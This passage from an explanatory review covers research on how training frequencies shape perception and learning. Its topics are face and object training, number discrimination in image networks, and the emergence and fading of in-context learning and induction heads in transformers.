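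It is less clear that training changed which facial features people used. *Learning History Modulates Recognition but Produces Limited Changes in Feature Use* (McCarthy, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of training, then had participants choose which of two randomly altered faces looked more like a target. Participants repeated this 500 times for each race, and their choices were used to estimate how much each feature contributed. Feature use differed very little between races that participants had learned to identify, learned to categorize or not trained on, even though recognition differed. A spreading transform could produce this result by amplifying differences in features that people already used. But all participants studied one target face from each race before the test, which could have made the conditions more alike.

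Different kinds of training can also change the brain differently. In *Beyond Shape*, Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009) taught one group to identify invented objects individually and another to sort the same objects into categories. Activity in part of the right fusiform gyrus, which contains the face area, increased after training in individual identification.

Words can lead a learner to tell individuals apart or group them together, without any explicit instruction to compare them. A proper name such as "Mickey Mouse" applies to one individual, while a category term such as "house mouse" applies to many. In *Causal Influence of Linguistic Learning on Perceptual and Conceptual Processing*, Nguyen, Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller (2024) studied this difference in a network of 12 areas, with the areas and their connections modeled on parts of the human brain. The network learned by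 strengthening or weakening connections according to which neurons were active together, instead of by correcting errors.

The network received each object or action as a pattern of 12 active neurons in each of two input areas, one for vision and one for hand movement. In each area, all members of a category shared six of these neurons, and each member had six of its own. The network learned three members of each of ten categories, either without words, with one word per category, or with a different word for each member. Training in all three conditions started from identical copies of the same 12 randomly initialized networks.

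Category terms greatly increased the number of neurons that responded to every member of a category and reduced the number that responded to only one. They also made the patterns for different members more similar. Proper names largely preserved the neurons specific to individual members and limited the increase in shared ones. This difference arises because a category term is active whenever any member appears, so it becomes linked most strongly to the features that all members have. A proper name is active with only one member, so it also becomes linked to that member's own features.

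In the main simulations, each category term occurred with three members, so it appeared three times as often as any proper name. Nguyen and colleagues also ran simulations that balanced how often the words were presented. They tested the networks on new members of the trained categories, but not on new categories. Because patterns from different categories had no input neurons in common, the design was also poorly suited to detecting a general improvement in discrimination.

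### When a discrimination fails or reverses

The distinction between few and many should apply to any kind of object, and animals and young children can learn it. In *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023) tested whether image networks could learn it too. They trained networks to label images of one or two circles "few" and images of six or seven "many", then tested the networks on new images, including some with three, four or five circles.

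The images came in six types. In one, all circles were the same size. In others, the total white area or the total circumference stayed the same regardless of the number of circles. Some images showed filled circles and others only outlines. For each type, training used 100 images of each of the four numbers. When tested on the same type of image it was trained on, Swin, a vision transformer that processes images at several scales, had an average error below 1% on the trained numbers for five of the six types.

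Performance often collapsed when the stimulus type changed. Some networks gave the same answer for every number. Networks trained on filled circles with a constant total circumference often reversed their answers on other types, labeling small numbers "many" and large numbers "few".

Geometry suggests why. If n equal circles have a total circumference C, each has a radius of C/(2πn), and their total area is

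n × π × [C/(2πn)]² = C²/(4πn).

In the training images, seven circles cover one seventh as much area as one circle, so a network can solve the training task by answering "many" when there is little white. But when all circles are the same size, seven of them cover seven times as much area as one, and the same rule gives the wrong answer. Kajić and Nematzadeh proposed this explanation but did not test it by changing the area directly.

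Training on five of the six types improved transfer to the sixth, especially for Swin and ResNet-50. This gave the networks five times as many images as well as more variety, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The result fits the idea that transfer improves when no single shortcut works for all the training images, but the networks still failed on outlined circles with a constant total circumference.

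A network can fail to transfer a discrimination even when its representation contains the relevant information. A Swin network trained on images with constant total area grouped images of same-sized circles into clusters by number, arranged in numerical order. It still classified these images poorly, possibly because its output layer relied on other differences in the representation. A new output layer trained on a few labelled images might be able to distinguish the numbers. Similarly, a new output layer allowed the Cottrell group's expert networks to use differences between Greebles that their hidden layers already represented.

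## How skewed training frequencies affect learning new categories from context

The expert networks in the Greeble experiments had to change their weights to learn new objects, but a transformer can sometimes label a member of a new category without further training. For example, its input might contain a picture of a sieve labelled "0", a picture of a ladle labelled "1", and finally an unlabelled picture of a different sieve. The transformer can answer "0" by matching the last picture to the first and copying the first picture's label. This is called in-context learning. With in-weights learning, the transformer instead retrieves a label stored in its weights during training, as an ordinary classifier does. Only in-context learning can work for a category absent from training. Which method a transformer learns depends partly on how often each category appears in training.

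### Training on known characters and testing on new ones

Chan and colleagues studied this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each input to their 12-layer transformer contained eight labeled drawings, then a ninth (the query) for the transformer to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training.

In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the query and three showed one other character, so the transformer could not succeed by copying the most common label. It could answer either by matching the query to a drawing in the context or by using what its weights stored about the character. The other sequences contained random characters, so the context rarely included the answer.

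To test in-context learning, the researchers showed four drawings of each of two characters that were absent from training, labeled the characters 0 and 1 at random, and then showed another drawing of one of them as the query. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context.

A larger share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, and in-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. With 16 times as many characters, each one appears a sixteenth as often, but that does not fully explain the weaker in-weights learning. The transformer with 1,600 characters had stored their labels less well even after the same number of presentations per character.

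In-context learning also tended to be stronger when the drawings within a class varied than when each class was a single unchanging drawing. Variation hampered both storage and matching, but it hampered storage more.

The transformers' matching ability transferred almost completely to new categories. They did only slightly better on trained characters randomly relabeled 0 and 1 than on new characters. Recurrent networks of similar size never exceeded chance on the same test, so the data alone do not produce the ability.

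### The effect of power-law class frequencies

In those experiments every character was equally common, and no transformer was good at both methods. Chan and colleagues then gave 12,800 classes, which they made by rotating and flipping the characters, power-law frequencies. The formula given earlier implies these shares of training:

| Exponent | Ten most common classes | All other classes | Effective number of classes |
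|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.08% | 99.9% | 12,800 |
| 1 | 29% | 71% | 61 |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 1.4 |

At exponent 0, the transformer learned from context but stored almost nothing. As the exponent rose, it got better at retrieving the labels of the ten most common classes and worse at learning new ones from context. Of the exponents tested, only 1 gave accuracy clearly above chance on both. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern at exponents 0, 1 and 2, although neither ability reached its best level at 1. At least for this task and length of training, the two abilities therefore coexist in a range that includes 1 and lies between 0 and 2.

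Even at exponent 1, the transformer had trouble combining the two abilities. The in-context test counted only its preference between the labels 0 and 1. When the transformer could choose any label, its accuracy on new characters was lower because it often chose one that was not in the context. Although it could match the drawings, it did not always use the match to choose a label.

In-weights accuracy on the other 12,790 classes was at chance for every exponent. The transformer could still have stored a few dozen of these classes, since that would barely change an average over all of them.

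### How the matching circuit forms

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and a classifier. Random clusters of points replaced the characters. The network matched items with an induction head, the kind of circuit that repeated text weakened in the language models described earlier. It works in four steps:

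1. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it.
2. The layer copies that item's content into the label's representation, separately from the label's own content.
3. In the second layer, the query attends to the label whose copied content matches its own.
4. The layer copies that label to the query's position, and the classifier outputs it.

During a slow phase, the network learned to choose at random among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, which raised its accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. Then the circuit appeared suddenly, with both attention patterns forming together, and accuracy rose quickly.

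Reddy's simplified model shows why the two layers depend on each other. Let b be the strength of the first layer's preference for the preceding item, and a the strength of the second layer's preference for matching content. With eight labelled items, the query's attention to the correct label is

e^y / (e^y + 16), where y = a × e^b / (e^b + 8).

If a and b are both zero, the correct label gets 6% of the attention. Raising only b to 5 leaves this at 6%, raising only a to 5 increases it to 10%, and raising both to 5 increases it to 88%. As in the two-layer network discussed earlier, improving either layer alone has little effect.

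The slow phase also helped the circuit begin to form. When Reddy put all the labels in every context, so that choosing randomly among the labels in the context gave no advantage, only two of six networks learned to match.

### Why rare classes favour matching

Reddy suggests that storing labels and matching compete to lower the loss. A common class appears often enough for the network to store its label quickly. Storing thousands of rare classes one by one is slow, but a single matching circuit works for all of them. Once that circuit has formed, the loss is close to zero on every class, and storage nearly stops. At exponents well above 1, the rare classes contribute too little loss for the circuit to form. At exponents below 1, the matching circuit forms first if there are enough classes to make storage slow.

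A network can learn both storage and matching, as Reddy's did when it was trained on a mix of sequences that only storage could solve and sequences that only matching could solve.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a paper by a different group, put numbers on the trade-off. In their theory, a model learns a stored prediction and an in-context prediction for each input, then uses whichever has the lower expected loss. After n examples of an input, the stored prediction's loss exceeds the best possible by at most about

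((C − 1)/2) × ln(n)/n,

where C is the number of labels. With ten labels, this is 1.04 after 10 examples, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The in-context prediction doesn't improve in this way, because attention always gives some weight to irrelevant labels. With the paper's example settings and five irrelevant labels out of eight, its loss cannot fall below 0.19. Storage therefore becomes the better method after roughly 100 examples.

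Suppose 100 examples were enough for a model to memorize any class, and the training data had 12,800 classes whose frequencies followed a power law with exponent 1. The most common class would reach 100 examples after about 1,000 training sequences, and the rarest after about 13 million. Between those points, the model would do best to memorize common classes and identify rare ones by matching them to examples in the context. This would explain why both abilities can coexist, but it also implies that they may do so only temporarily.

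Bryan Chan and colleagues got consistent results with a small transformer trained on five common classes, which made up 90% of the data, and five rare ones. As the training set grew, in-context learning disappeared sooner for the common classes than for the rare ones. It lasted longer with 95 rare classes instead of five, and it never disappeared when the items were too noisy to store reliably.

### In-context learning can fade

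The theory predicts that in-context learning fades when storage eventually gives a lower loss than matching. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that it also fades when matching can solve every training example. They repeated the Omniglot experiment with 1,600 equally common characters and only bursty sequences, but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then fell while the training loss kept improving.

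When training frequencies followed a power law with exponent 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly, but with exponent 2 it never appeared. In-context learning also lasted longer in a wider transformer, perhaps because the two methods competed less for space in its representations.

Penalizing large weights appeared to stop the fading throughout the runs, but the transformer then stored few or no labels. The penalty worked when applied only to the image encoder or the feed-forward layers, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This fits the role of feed-forward layers in recalling facts, described earlier.

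Reddy's networks showed no such fading. He suggests that larger transformers trained on a finite set of images may slowly memorize them, whereas his small network was trained on new variations of each item.

### What replaces it and what preserves it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer with two labelled drawings in each context. The transformer ended up using a hybrid method, in which it attended to the label in the context that its weights associated with the query and copied it, even if that label followed the wrong drawing. When the correct label was missing from the context, accuracy was barely above chance. The hybrid method doesn't work for a new character because the weights associate no label with it.

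The hybrid reused part of the matching circuit. Second-layer heads kept copying labels, while first-layer heads switched from attending to the preceding drawing to attending to the current position. At stages of training after the circuit had formed, replacing the second layer's weights with its final ones hardly changed the transformer's behaviour.

The two methods also helped each other. When the researchers reassigned labels in every sequence, so that only matching could work, training made little progress for a long time. But the transformer quickly learned to match when it was given second-layer weights from the end of an ordinary run. In-context learning may therefore appear early because it shares parts with the hybrid and the rest of its circuit is faster to learn.

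The later disappearance of in-context learning seems to depend on small errors in matching. Two drawings of the same character differ, so the query never perfectly matches a drawing in the context, whereas a stored label stays the same. When the researchers made one of the drawings in the context identical to the query, in-context learning persisted. In a 12-layer transformer, the same change also prevented any sign of decline during the run.

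Changing the architecture can also help. Chen and colleagues found that transformers good at in-weights learning grouped the query's representations by character, while those good at in-context learning grouped them by the label given in the context. They built a network that encodes the query and the context in separate pathways and combines them only at the end. It did well on tests of both kinds of learning under a range of class frequencies, so the trade-off between them is partly a property of the standard transformer.

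*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 12-layer transformer with a grown model, which started with four layers and added copies of them, and a looped model, which applied the same four layers three times. The grown and looped models kept more of their in-context learning on Omniglot than the ordinary model did, but stored fewer labels. The grown model performed much like an ordinary four-layer one, so its advantage may come from its shallow start. The effect of depth itself is unsettled. Chen and colleagues found stronger in-context learning with 12 layers than with four, while Singh and colleagues (2023) found no consistent trend.

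Fading can occur without an induction head. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a task where none forms, and attributes it to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found it even in kernel regression, where the similarity between any two inputs is fixed. Each input contained examples of a linear function, and the model had to predict another value of that function.

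The best possible predictor on the training functions identifies which of them the examples came from. A simpler predictor, which fits a line to the examples, also works for new functions. Kernel regression first learned a close approximation to this simpler predictor. With more data, it learned finer details of the training functions, which shifted its answers on new functions toward the nearest training function. In transformers, removing those details without changing the number of training functions substantially delayed memorization. The number of training tasks may therefore matter less than the amount of detail there is to memorize.

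### The frequency of a class and of a single exemplar

In these studies, making a character more common also makes each of its drawings more common, so the results do not show whether the frequency of the character or of the drawing matters. In 2023, Singh and colleagues ran a comparison that partly separates the two. One training set had 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other had 1,600 classes of 160. Both had 256,000 images, so with uniform sampling each image appeared equally often in both sets, but each class appeared eight times as often in the second. In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with the 12,800-class set.

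This suggests that rare classes favour matching even when the frequency of each image stays fixed. However, the sets also labelled rotated and flipped drawings differently, as separate classes in the first and as extra members of existing classes in the second. With the second set, the transformer therefore had to treat very different images as the same character, which makes matching harder.

Another comparison varied the number of images per class while keeping the number of classes fixed. Going from 10 to 20 images per class, which halves the frequency of each image, raised the peak of in-context learning but made the later decline steeper. Going from 20 to 160 lowered the peak. Making each image rarer therefore does not consistently help in-context learning.

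Exact repetition can make matching either less necessary or easier, depending on where it occurs. If a class always consists of the same image, the transformer can store its label easily, so matching is less necessary. If an image recurs within one sequence but the class still varies across sequences, matching becomes easier but storing the label does not. *The emergence of sparse attention* found that repetition across training can also speed up the learning of attention.

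None of these experiments made one drawing dominate its class while keeping every class equally common, as in the skewed cup set.

### How far the results apply to large language models

Large language models do form induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes earlier findings that these heads form very early in models of any size with at least two layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they formed in one set of models after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at the same time as the models' use of context improved sharply.

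*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on invented sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights still did better than chance, so larger models may have other ways to use context. Kapl and colleagues found that heads which carry a representation of the task also contribute to learning from examples.

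The link to word frequencies is weaker. Natural language combines Zipf's law with a tendency for words to cluster within a text, the same conditions that produced both abilities on Omniglot, but the best exponent may depend on the task, the model and the length of training. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) conclude that heavy-tailed training distributions make it easier to identify the right task when conditions change, but harm generalization when data are scarce.

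In the most direct test of this conflict in a large language model, Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion weights, to memorize the home cities of eight people. They then wrote prompts that placed one of these people in a different city and asked where the person lived. The original model answered with the city in the prompt, while the fine-tuned model sometimes answered with the memorized one. This shows that memorized facts can override context for the same people, but not that fine-tuning made the model worse at learning about new people.

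Kapl and colleagues trained language models with up to 3 billion weights and found that the grown and looped versions benefited more from context than ordinary ones. However, they tested for fading only on Omniglot. A test in a language model would require measuring how well the model learns invented words from context throughout a long training run, and repeating the run with different word frequencies.
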